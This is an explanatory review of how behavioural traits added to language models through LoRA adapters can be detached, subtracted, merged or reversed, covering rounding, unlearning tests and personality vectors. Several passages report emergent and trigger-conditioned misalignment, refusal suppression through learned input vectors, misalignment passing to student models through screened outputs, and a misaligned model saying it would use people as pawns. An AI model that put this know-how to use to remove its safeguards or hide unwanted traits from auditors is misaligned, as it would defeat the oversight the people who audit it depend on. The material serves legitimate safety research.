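# Removing, combining and reversing behavioural traits added to language models through adapters

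## Adapters, weight deltas and dispositions

A language model produces text by passing numerical representations of words through a series of matrices, which hold a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, say, or answers in Korean, or takes a friendlier tone. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that records what fine-tuning changed, and that people can store, share and attach to the original model. Many adapters teach skills. Others give a model something closer to a character trait, making it more agreeable, more sycophantic (readier to endorse whatever the user believes) or more inclined to refuse harmful requests. Because adapters are separate objects, people add them together, subtract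 them and remove them, hoping that the traits will combine, reverse or disappear accordingly.

### Fine-tuning and the weight delta

The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under discussion, and it may already have had extensive training. For example, *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) describes training personality traits into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

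Write W_0 for one weight matrix of the base model and W_ft for the same matrix after fine-tuning. The weight delta is the difference between them, entry by entry:

ΔW = W_ft − W_0

θ usually denotes all the weights of a model, and the delta of the whole model is τ = θ_ft − θ_0. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named τ a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, and much of the literature has kept the name. Sun and colleagues call the same object a personality vector.

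A delta defined this way can contain more than the trait its makers intended. Training on thousands of friendly dialogues changes whichever weights make those dialogues more probable, and the delta contains all of these changes, including any that affect answer length or conversation format.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the delta is as large as the model. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each new task meant storing another 175 billion numbers.

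### LoRA

That cost led Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, to propose low-rank adaptation, now the usual way of making adapters. They leave W_0 frozen and force the delta into the form of a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W_0 has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small, such as 4 or 16. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model. For an input x, the layer computes W_0x + (α/r)BAx, which is the old output plus a correction scaled by the constant α.

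An adapter of rank r for a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs holds r(n_in + n_out) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also states. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while its rank-16 adapter has 16 × 8192 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, which shrank the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes in all, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

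A rank-r delta can respond to only r independent features of a layer's input. Hu and colleagues guessed that most adaptation needs only a small r, and on their tasks a rank of one or two was often enough. A small delta can still make a large difference to behaviour, because it applies to every input to the layer, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

An operator can run a model with a LoRA adapter in two ways. The first is to keep A and B in a separate file and compute the correction alongside the frozen weights, which makes adapters easy to swap. The second is to fold the adapter in by computing W = W_0 + (α/r)BA once and storing the result. The folded model has the same shape as the base model and runs as fast. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting the product recovers W_0, but this requires the adapter, because someone with only the folded weights cannot tell which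 part of each number came from it. Whether removal is clean in practice has to be tested on the model itself.

*Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. The paper studies image generators, and its figure does not separate their adapters from those for language models. Each adapter comes from its own training run, and people usually treat it as a finished artifact.

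### What a disposition is, and how researchers measure one

A disposition, or trait, is a tendency that a model shows across many prompts. A model counts as rude if its rate of rude replies is raised over several hundred varied questions, not if it gives a single rude reply. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open whether a model has feelings or a self. Any claim to have removed or reversed a trait therefore depends on how the trait was measured, and the measurements in use differ considerably.

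Researchers most often measure these traits by using a second language model as a judge. In the protocol followed by Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the judge rates each free-form answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, the absence of harmful intent) and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes incoherent answers. The resulting rates are less exact than they look. Nadaf found that the judge used only about ten distinct values, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly counts how often the judge gave one particular score. The rate also depends on the questions. In earlier work that introduced the protocol, Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

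Researchers measure personality with questionnaires borrowed from psychology. Sun and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory, whose 44 items cover openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Language models often give unreliable answers when asked to rate themselves, so Sun and colleagues posed the items as interview questions, let the model reply in prose and had a GPT model score the replies from 1 to 5. They checked those scores against human judgements. The base model scored 2.80 for extraversion, a version fine-tuned to be extraverted scored 4.48 and one fine-tuned to be introverted scored 1.95. The base model already scored 4.24 for openness, which leaves little room to detect an increase. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) instead uses a multiple-choice questionnaire and treats the scores as stable tendencies. The format doesn't support a reading that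 strong, because a model can choose the option "kind" without being kind to users.

Some traits need a purpose-built test. To measure sycophancy, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, for example asking for the capital of France while suggesting that it is London. The increase in errors when the mistaken belief is added shows how much the model defers to it.

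Safety work mostly relies on two rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and a high rate is desirable for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. It can be measured with prompts fixed beforehand (static) or with prompts that an attacker tunes to the model (adaptive). A low static rate gives little assurance against an adaptive attack.

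Two attack success rates may not be comparable even when both are static. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to specify whether success means the model did not refuse, the model gave useful help, or someone completed the harmful task. It also asks them to specify whether the percentage counts answers or requests. Counting requests instead of answers can change the figure severalfold. If an attacker tries each request ten times and each try has an independent 5% chance of working, 5% of answers are successes, but about 40% of requests succeed at least once.

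### The merging formula

Since deltas are lists of numbers in matching positions, one can add several of them to the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, give the general form:

θ = θ_0 + Σ λ_i τ_i

Each τ_i is the delta of one fine-tuned model, and the coefficient λ_i scales it. With a single delta, λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between weaken the trait, values above 1 take it beyond anything the training produced, and negative values subtract the delta. There is no theoretical rule for choosing λ. Ilharco and colleagues chose theirs by testing values on held-out data. Song and Zheng describe the choice as a trade-off, since a larger coefficient strengthens the target behaviour but puts general ability at greater risk.

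Scaling a weight delta controls one trait at a time surprisingly well. Sun and colleagues varied the coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0 for each of ten personality vectors and found that it correlated above 0.9 with the questionnaire score. Agreeableness could be set anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9. At a coefficient of 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it cared only for people who could help it reach its goals. At 2, it told the reader that it would use them as a pawn and throw them away. Performance on a test of instruction-following stayed stable over the range. This is good evidence that scaling a delta scales the trait, but weaker evidence that it changes nothing else, because a personality questionnaire would miss most other changes.

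Merging works only among models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same base. The base matters because a network's internal units have no natural order. One can shuffle the units of a layer, adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, and get a network that computes the same thing with its weights in different positions. The entry in row 10, column 20 therefore has no common meaning in two independently trained models, and averaging their weights usually produces a model that doesn't work. Models fine-tuned from one base inherit its ordering, and they tend to stay close enough together that the points between them in weight space are also working models.

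Combining two LoRA adapters correctly means adding their products, B_1A_1 + B_2A_2. Adding the factors first and then multiplying introduces the cross terms B_1A_2 and B_2A_1, which neither training run produced. Even the correct sum assumes that the deltas do not interfere with each other. Song and Zheng state this assumption explicitly, and several methods try to make it less necessary by reducing interference.

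### Activation directions and emergent misalignment

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations vary with the text it processes. They form a long vector at every layer for each word or word fragment. An activation direction is a direction in the space of these vectors that is associated with a trait. Researchers usually find one by subtracting one average activation from another. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracts the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones; *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) contrasts prompts that induce a trait with prompts that suppress it. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, and x is the current activation, replacing x with x + αr strengthens the trait, with α setting the strength of the change, and replacing x with x − (x·r)r projects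 the direction out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both operations and disputes that a single direction accounts for refusal.

Weight deltas are related to activation directions because a weight delta acts by shifting activations. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that most of a trait adapter's effect remains when this shift is the same for every input.

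Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect went away, which suggests that the model had picked up the apparent intent behind the code. This reduction does not always replicate. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, the insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases and the educational version in 4.5 to 8.0%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that the degree of misalignment varies from one question to the next.

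Nadaf also found a small group of activation directions, present before any harmful fine-tuning, that seem to carry the general trait. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Projecting them out throughout fine-tuning cut the rate from 27.7% to zero, but also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. These results come from one model, but the published misaligned models that Nadaf examined were LoRA adapters, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Labelling such an adapter by its training topic would not reveal the broader misalignment.

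### Separate files and separate traits

The same thing can happen with a trait that people want. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the factual content intact, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They used rank-8 LoRA adapters for four open-weight models and full fine-tuning for the fifth, GPT-4o. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every task. Error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, including 8.6 on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap grew to 11 points when the user voiced a false belief. Fine-tuning alone did not explain the errors, because three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when trained on the same conversations in a cold, terse style. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model.

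It is less clear whether safety also suffered. Ibrahim and colleagues saw similar refusal rates on a standard list of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak (talk out of their refusals). Both findings can be true, since a model may refuse a blunt request but comply with a disguised one.

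An adapter is a separate file that its owner can copy, scale or delete, but the trait it adds may be tied to other traits. The warmth adapters held both a friendlier manner and a readiness to agree with falsehoods in the same few matrices, although nobody had intended the second. How far a trait can be removed, combined with others or reversed therefore depends on whether it is separate from the rest of the model's behaviour.

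## Detaching an adapter, and what clean removal means

### Four ways to remove a trait

Researchers who report removing a trait from a model may have done any of four things. Detaching means running the base model without the adapter, so every layer computes W_0x without the correction (α/r)BAx. Subtraction means taking a scaled weight delta away from a model's weights. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs, for example by projecting out an activation direction or adding an instruction to the prompt. Training away means training the model further on examples without the trait until the trait stops appearing.

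The operations differ in what happens to the weight changes that produced the trait. Detaching removes all of them. Subtraction does so only if the subtracted delta matches the one that was added and the weights haven't changed since. Training the trait away adds new changes on top of the old ones, and suppression leaves the old ones in place. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models to refuse harmful requests and confined the weight delta to part of the network. To suppress the refusals, they searched for 20 artificial input vectors that cancel the delta's effect when placed before a prompt. With these vectors, the refusal rate of one model, Vicuna-7B, fell from 98.0% to 74.5%, close to the 76.5% it had before the fine-tuning. The refusals return as soon as the vectors are left out, because the vectors don't change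 the weights.

### Five tests

Vicuna refused three quarters of harmful requests before anyone trained it to refuse more, so "gone" cannot mean a rate of zero. It has to mean the base model's rate. On that understanding, removal is clean if it passes five tests:

1. On ordinary prompts, the trait appears no more often than in the base model.
2. The same is true of prompts that resemble the data that taught the trait.
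3. Other behaviour and abilities match the base model's.
4. The model assigns the same probabilities to its possible outputs as the base model does.
5. If someone trains the trait in again, it returns no faster than the base model first learned it.

A model that passes the first test may still fail the second. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. In another experiment, insecure code made up 20% of the training data. Misalignment stayed below 0.4% on ordinary prompts but reached 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. In both experiments the harmful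 examples were mixed with harmless data from the start, but they also saw a weaker form of the same pattern after retraining on harmless conversations.

The third test detects removals that remove more than intended. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods of training models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much, even on questions that the models got wrong without help. An evaluation that used only wrong hints would have missed the effect on correct ones.

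The fourth test needs a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and the usual choice is the KL divergence. If P(v) is the base model's probability for the next word fragment v, and Q(v) is the treated model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)]

which is zero only when P and Q agree everywhere. For Vicuna's refusals, Lin and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.014 from the base. They also trained Mistral-7B to write in the style of Shakespeare and suppressed the style in the same way. The style score dropped to 0.07 out of 5, exactly the base model's score, but the divergence was 2.05. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 42.3% against the base model's 59.8%. The style had gone, but the base model had not come back.

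The result also depends on the prompts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares models that have supposedly forgotten some facts with one that had the same training without those facts. It finds that a model that still holds some of the knowledge can score well when the divergence is measured on prompts from training.

The fifth test looks for traces that do not show in behaviour by measuring how readily the model relearns what was removed. One method is to count the training steps needed to reach a set level of performance, as *Lost but not erased* (2026) does with speech models that relearn a language. Another is to fix the amount of training and measure how much comes back, as *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) does by giving every model the same five passes over 50 documents. Both measures mislead if the treated model starts with more of the trait than the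 base, since it then has less to relearn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore adds a comparison between models with nearly equal starting accuracy. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) adjusts statistically for remaining behaviour and still finds an advantage in relearning, although neither of its two adjustments is decisive alone. These studies all concern facts or languages, and dispositions may behave differently.

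### Why detaching passes

Detaching a separate adapter from an untouched base model passes all five tests, and we can know this without running them. Removing the adapter leaves exactly the base model's weights. A model's output probabilities depend only on its weights and its input, so the detached model gives the same probabilities as the base model for every prompt, including prompts no tester would think of. It therefore passes the first four tests. The fifth concerns how fast the trait returns with retraining, which depends on the starting weights, the training data and the training settings. If these are the same as the first time, the trait returns as fast as it was first learned, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

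This argument holds for any trait. For example, if a warmth adapter also makes a model agree with falsehoods, removing the adapter removes both effects.

Clean removal depends on the adapter file being the only thing that changed. Some adapter formats contain more than the matrices B and A. *Sol-H3* (2026), which is about speeding up a video generator, describes one that keeps the low-rank factors separate but writes extra corrections directly into the base parameters. Switching off the factors would leave those corrections in place. An operator can check for this by comparing a checksum of the loaded weights with one from the original file. If an operator detaches an adapter in the middle of a conversation, the earlier replies are also still part of the input and may influence the tone of the next one, so a fair test starts a new conversation.

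Operators often fold adapters into the weights because separate adapters slow a model down. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports that, when Qwen3-8B handles one request at a time, a single rank-64 adapter adds 16% to its response time with 16-bit base weights and 43% with 4-bit ones. Services with many adapters tend to accept the delay, since each folded adapter needs its own full copy of the model.

### Folding and unfolding at low precision

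Folding is reversible in exact arithmetic, but computers round the results. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The numbers it can represent are about 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.0039 apart between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, is nearer to 1.0 than to 1.0078, the next value the computer can store, so it is rounded to 1.0 and the update is lost. If someone later subtracts the adapter, the result is 0.997, which is rounded to about 0.996. The weight is now about 0.004 below its original value, a larger change than the 0.003 the adapter was supposed to add.

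This example is somewhat atypical because the spacing changes at 1.0. A weight of 1.1016 rounds back to 1.1016 after both the addition and the subtraction. Rounding during folding moves the sum by at most half a step. If the spacing is the same at the sum and the original weight, subtracting the update gives a value within half a step of the original weight, which rounds to that weight except in an exact tie. Errors occur at powers of two, where the spacing changes, and in weights that are small compared with their updates. If a weight is 0.001 and the update is 0.1, bfloat16 stores the sum to the nearest 0.0005, and subtraction returns about 0.00107. Unfolding therefore restores many weights exactly but leaves some slightly wrong, and without the base model there is no direct way to check which.

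Rounding also changes the trait when the adapter is merged into the model's weights. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, merged a small adapter into a 120-billion-parameter model. An update survives in bfloat16 only if it is at least roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of the weight, and only 2.6% of the updates were that large. Rounding removed about two thirds of the delta's overall size. The remainder pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity to the original delta of about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction. In a version of the model with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, rounding removed 93% of the delta's size.

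Sandha and colleagues had deliberately made their adapter unusually small, and larger updates survive better. In the same training run, the share of the update that survived rose from 7% at step 5 to 38% at the end. But larger adapters are affected too. Gupta and colleagues folded 51 trained adapters into bfloat16 weights, and for 48 of them the results changed by more than a preset tolerance. In the video generator, *Sol-H3* reports a 35% error relative to the separate adapter after folding into bfloat16, and 6% when the folded weights stayed in 32-bit format. Testing a persona adapter before folding therefore tests a somewhat different model from the one users get, and a trait that looks weak after folding may have been rounded away.

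### Training on top of a trait

Clean removal is harder when training continues after the adapter is folded in. Let θ_0 be the base, τ_1 the delta of the folded adapter and τ_2 the delta of the later training. The final model is θ_0 + τ_1 + τ_2, and subtracting the adapter leaves θ_0 + τ_2. No training run produced that model. The later training started from θ_0 + τ_1, so τ_2 fits a model that had the trait. Suppose τ_1 makes a model flattering and the later data consist of blunt medical advice. Part of τ_2 will then probably counteract the flattery, and removing τ_1 could leave the model curter than the base.

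The right comparison in this case is the model that the later training would have produced from θ_0. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) built such a reference for factual knowledge. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on facts about 200 fictional authors and then on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. To remove the facts about a tenth of the authors, they trained the original model on those facts alone and subtracted a scaled copy of the delta from the final model. After the subtraction, the model avoided the true facts on 83% of questions, as often as the reference did, but its answers resembled the reference's on only 45%, up from 24% before.

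The reference scored 98% on that second measure, but it was being compared with its own answers. Two models that were never trained on the authors would presumably give different answers about people who do not exist, so the gap overstates the residue. The result worsened to 73% and 37% when Rezaei and colleagues computed the delta from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) already trained on the authors, which is more informative than the gap. A delta seems to describe a trait best when the model it starts from does not already have the trait.

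A better formula is unlikely to solve this in general. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the outcome of methods that use only the data to be forgotten depends on the order of the earlier training stages. Such a method cannot always reproduce the retrained model if it ignores that order.

The same dependence arises between adapters when a second one is trained while the first is attached. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this dependence in *Inoculation Adapters*. They train one adapter on an unwanted trait, freeze it, and leave it attached while they train a new adapter on data that contain both that trait and a wanted one. They then discard the first adapter. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to reproduce it. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes an earlier defence,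 Security Vectors, that applies the same principle with a frozen harmful adapter.

In one experiment by Riché and colleagues, the wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was the broad misalignment that comes from training on reckless sports advice. After they removed the first adapter, the second still produced French and was less misaligned than an adapter trained in the ordinary way. When they replaced the first adapter with random numbers of the same overall size, the results resembled those of ordinary training, so the contents of the first adapter matter. When the first adapter was instead one for an unrelated trait, removing it weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait. This may mean that the second adapter had learned to work properly only with the first one present.

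Detaching both adapters is still clean, since the base has not changed. Detaching only the first leaves the base with the second adapter, a combination that nobody trained, so its behaviour has to be measured separately. Riché and colleagues searched their models, by hand and with an automated auditor, for prompts that would bring the unwanted trait back. They found no such prompts that the simplest version of their method had introduced, though they describe the automated search as weak evidence.

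### Traits that pass through a model's outputs

Someone may also have trained another model on text that the adapted model produced. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs even though the outputs have no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A student fine-tuned on these numbers then often named the cat as its favourite animal.

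Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. In their experiments with open-weight models, it peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model did so in 8.9%.

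Misalignment seems to transfer more robustly through ordinary language. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had misaligned teachers answer harmless questions, then used another model to filter out answers that looked misaligned. Students based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the remaining answers were misaligned 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. The rate was 67.2% in a variant where the student wrote every answer and the teacher only scored the likelihood of each word fragment. With mathematics problems, it was about 25% in both setups. These results show that screening the text is not enough to prevent transfer, although a filter can miss a slight slant more easily in prose than in a list of numbers. These experiments, too, used LoRA adapters, so they do not refute Nief and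 colleagues on full fine-tuning.

Detaching the teacher's adapter does not remove the trait from the student, whose own weights now produce it. Checking the student only for the teacher's known trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that transfer occurs in clusters of related traits.

### What good records can restore

If the folded model is the only file left, its owner can't detach the adapter or run any of the five tests, which all require the base for comparison. A public base model can be downloaded again if someone noted the exact version. Researchers have also tried to reconstruct lost base models from fine-tuned ones, mainly among open-weight models. Keeping a copy of the base, with a checksum, avoids the problem. It also makes rounding harmless, because the owner can delete the folded model and return to the saved base instead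 of unfolding.

Removing a folded adapter cleanly after later training requires more extensive records. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate for every small batch, and kept a checkpoint from before the unwanted data. Replaying the log without 5% of the examples reproduced all 2,775,208,960 weights of a separate reference run, bit for bit. This worked only with the same software and hardware, and the log has to be made during the original training. Packing the remaining examples into new batches gave different weights, so there is no single model that "would have existed" without the trait. When the unwanted data are scattered through training, nearly all of it has to be repeated, but a folded adapter enters at one known point, so only the training after that point has to be.

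Good record-keeping can therefore fully solve the problems of rounding and a missing base. It only partly solves those of later training and jointly trained adapters, because an owner with a clean base and the original data must still pay to repeat the dependent training. The owner mostly cannot remove traits that have spread to other models through outputs. A list of the models trained on those outputs shows which ones to check, but whoever holds each model must roll it back or retrain it, and no such list exists for text that left through a public service.

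## Subtracting a trait by weight arithmetic

Detaching an adapter can only return a model to its base, and sometimes the base already has the unwanted trait. A chat model may flatter its users because of its developer's training, so there is no adapter to remove. To reduce the trait by weight arithmetic, a researcher trains a copy of the model to flatter even more, computes the weight delta (the copy's weights minus the original's), and subtracts it from the original model in the hope that the result flatters less.

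### Undoing and extrapolating

People use the word "subtraction" both for this edit and for a much safer one. The safer edit undoes a change that a model already contains, for instance because someone folded an adapter into its weights. Taking away a share λ of the delta τ gives

θ_ft − λτ = θ_0 + (1 − λ)τ

Subtracting the adapter's full weight change (λ = 1) gives the base model, apart from rounding. Values of λ between 0 and 1 leave a weaker version of the trait, with weights between those of the base model and the adapted model, both of which people can run and test.

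The remedy for a flattering base model subtracts a delta that the model never contained:

θ_0 − λτ

The weights θ_0 − τ lie on the opposite side of the base model θ_0 from the fine-tuned model θ_0 + τ. Ilharco and colleagues describe subtracting τ from the base as extrapolation, and no training run has produced the resulting model. Subtracting a folded adapter once restores the base, so an operator who subtracts it twice by mistake ends up with θ_0 − τ.

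Extrapolation is meant to change the base model, so the five tests of clean removal do not apply. The relevant test is whether the edit is selective, meaning that it reduces the trait below its level in the base model without changing other behaviour.

Elementary calculus gives a reason to expect selectivity when λ is small. Let S(θ) be a model's score on some measure of behaviour. Near the base,

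S(θ_0 − λτ) ≈ S(θ_0) − λ(g·τ) + (λ²/2)τᵀHτ

where g holds the first derivatives of S with respect to the weights and H the second derivatives. The term in λ reverses what adding the delta would do. The term in λ² is the same whether one adds or subtracts.

Subtracting τ changes the trait mainly through the first term, because τ comes from training that raised the trait. For general ability, the first term is probably small, because long training has left the base model close to a point where small steps in any direction make little difference. General ability is therefore lost mostly through the second term. Doubling λ then doubles the effect on the trait but quadruples the loss of general ability. The approximation fails at some distance from the base model, which can only be found by experiment.

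### Reversing a LoRA adapter

A LoRA file contains the factors B and A, and reversing the adapter means negating their product, BA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* by negating B and leaving A alone, which gives (−B)A = −BA. Negating only A would work equally well. Flipping the sign of every number in the file would change nothing, because (−B)(−A) = BA.

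Scaling can go wrong in a similar way. Multiplying both factors by λ multiplies their product by λ², so halving every number in the file gives a quarter of the delta. The coefficient has to go on one factor only.

Other adapter formats need their own rules for reversal. An (IA)³ adapter multiplies some of a layer's activations by a trained vector l, so a vector of ones leaves the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues reverse the adapter by replacing l with 2 − l. If fine-tuning amplified an activation by 10%, the reversed adapter shrinks it by 10%.

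### The first results, on toxic text

Ilharco and colleagues tried extrapolation on GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on internet comments rated highly toxic until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. In a sample of a thousand outputs, the toxic share fell from the original model's 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

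Their comparisons make the result more convincing. Adding a random delta of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the direction of the edit mattered. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxicity less than subtraction did, to 1.8%, and raised perplexity more, to 17.2. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the toxic comments less probable, eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model no longer produced language. Subtraction avoids this problem because the delta comes from an ordinary training run that converges, whereas gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument.

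Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA. Subtracting the toxic adapter at full strength cut toxic outputs from 5.8% to 0.1% and raised perplexity from 16.44 to 16.67. Subtracting the delta from full fine-tuning, at a λ of 0.5 chosen on validation data, left 2.0% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 16.94. They suggest that LoRA does better because it changes far fewer parameters and so disturbs the model less. The toxic adapter was also milder, producing 34.3% toxic outputs compared with 50.2% for full fine-tuning, which may have made it safer to subtract at full strength.

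They then applied the method to Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that makes the language model LLaMA follow instructions. They trained it further on 26,792 examples of toxic replies and subtracted the resulting change from the original adapter at λ = 0.4. On a hundred toxic instructions, the number of toxic replies fell from 20 to 6. GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 6.85 to 7.13 on these instructions but fell from 7.87 to 7.63 on a hundred ordinary ones.

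These are good results, but toxicity is a favourable case. A classifier can recognise it largely from the words used, and a model can avoid it without changing much else. A trait such as extraversion affects how a model talks about almost everything.

### Personality scores that fall either way

Sun and colleagues tested this harder case with their personality vectors. They used 100,000 dialogues, with 10,000 for each of ten conditions (a high and a low version of each Big Five trait). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each set to get ten deltas. Scaling and adding these deltas controls each trait closely, and over a wider range than a competing method that adjusts individual neurons. That method could move agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2 on the five-point scale. The deltas also transfer to related models. Adding the high-extraversion delta, made from English dialogues,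 raised the extraversion score of a Korean version of Llama from 3.15 to 4.44.

To test whether a trait can also be reversed, Sun and colleagues subtracted each delta once, at full strength, from the original model. If a delta simply encoded a position on a personality scale, subtracting the high-openness delta should make the model less open, and subtracting the low-openness delta should make it more open. The scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

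| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait delta added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Low-trait delta added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait delta subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait delta subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

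Subtracting the high-openness delta lowered openness from 4.24 to 2.28, as expected. But subtracting the low-openness delta also lowered it, to 3.44. Subtracting the low-trait delta lowered the score for all five traits, although extraversion fell by only 0.05. Sun and colleagues write that this "increased" the score, but their own table contradicts them. The oddest result was for neuroticism, where the delta trained to make the model calmer lowered the score to 2.20 when added and to 1.75 when subtracted.

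The deltas do contain some information about direction, because subtracting the high version always lowered the score more than subtracting the low version did. A simple model accounts for both facts. Suppose the two deltas for a trait share a part s and differ in a part d:

τ_high = s + d
τ_low = s − d

Subtracting them gives −s − d and −s + d. If removing s lowers the score more than adding d raises it, both subtractions lower the score. For openness, the drops were 1.96 and 0.80. Their average, 1.38, estimates the effect of removing the shared part, and half their difference, 0.58, estimates the effect of the trait itself. For extraversion, the shared effect (0.75) and the trait effect (0.70) are about equal. For neuroticism, the shared effect is more than four times the trait effect. These estimates are rough because questionnaire scores may not change in proportion to the weights.

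The shared part is probably the habit of talking like a person. All ten training sets are human-like conversation, and Sun and colleagues note that the deltas contain common conversational structures and emotional expressions as well as their target traits. After subtraction, the models' answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", despite a system prompt to imagine being a real person. The judge's scale starts at 1 for "not at all", with 3 as neutral, so such a disclaimer could easily earn a low score on any trait. The extraversion score of 1.35 may therefore reflect a model that has stopped playing a human character rather than one that has become introverted.

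Sun and colleagues found that the ten weight deltas overlap, with cosine similarities above 0.3. Independent directions in a space of billions of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, and opposite directions would have a similarity of −1. If every pair had a similarity of 0.3, a single common direction could account for 30% of each delta's squared length.

General damage from a large edit could also lower every score, through the λ² term. Subtracting a random delta of the same size, as Ilharco and colleagues did for toxicity, would help distinguish this explanation from the loss of a shared habit. Sun and colleagues found that instruction-following stayed stable, but they tested this only when adding deltas, so their result doesn't rule out such damage.

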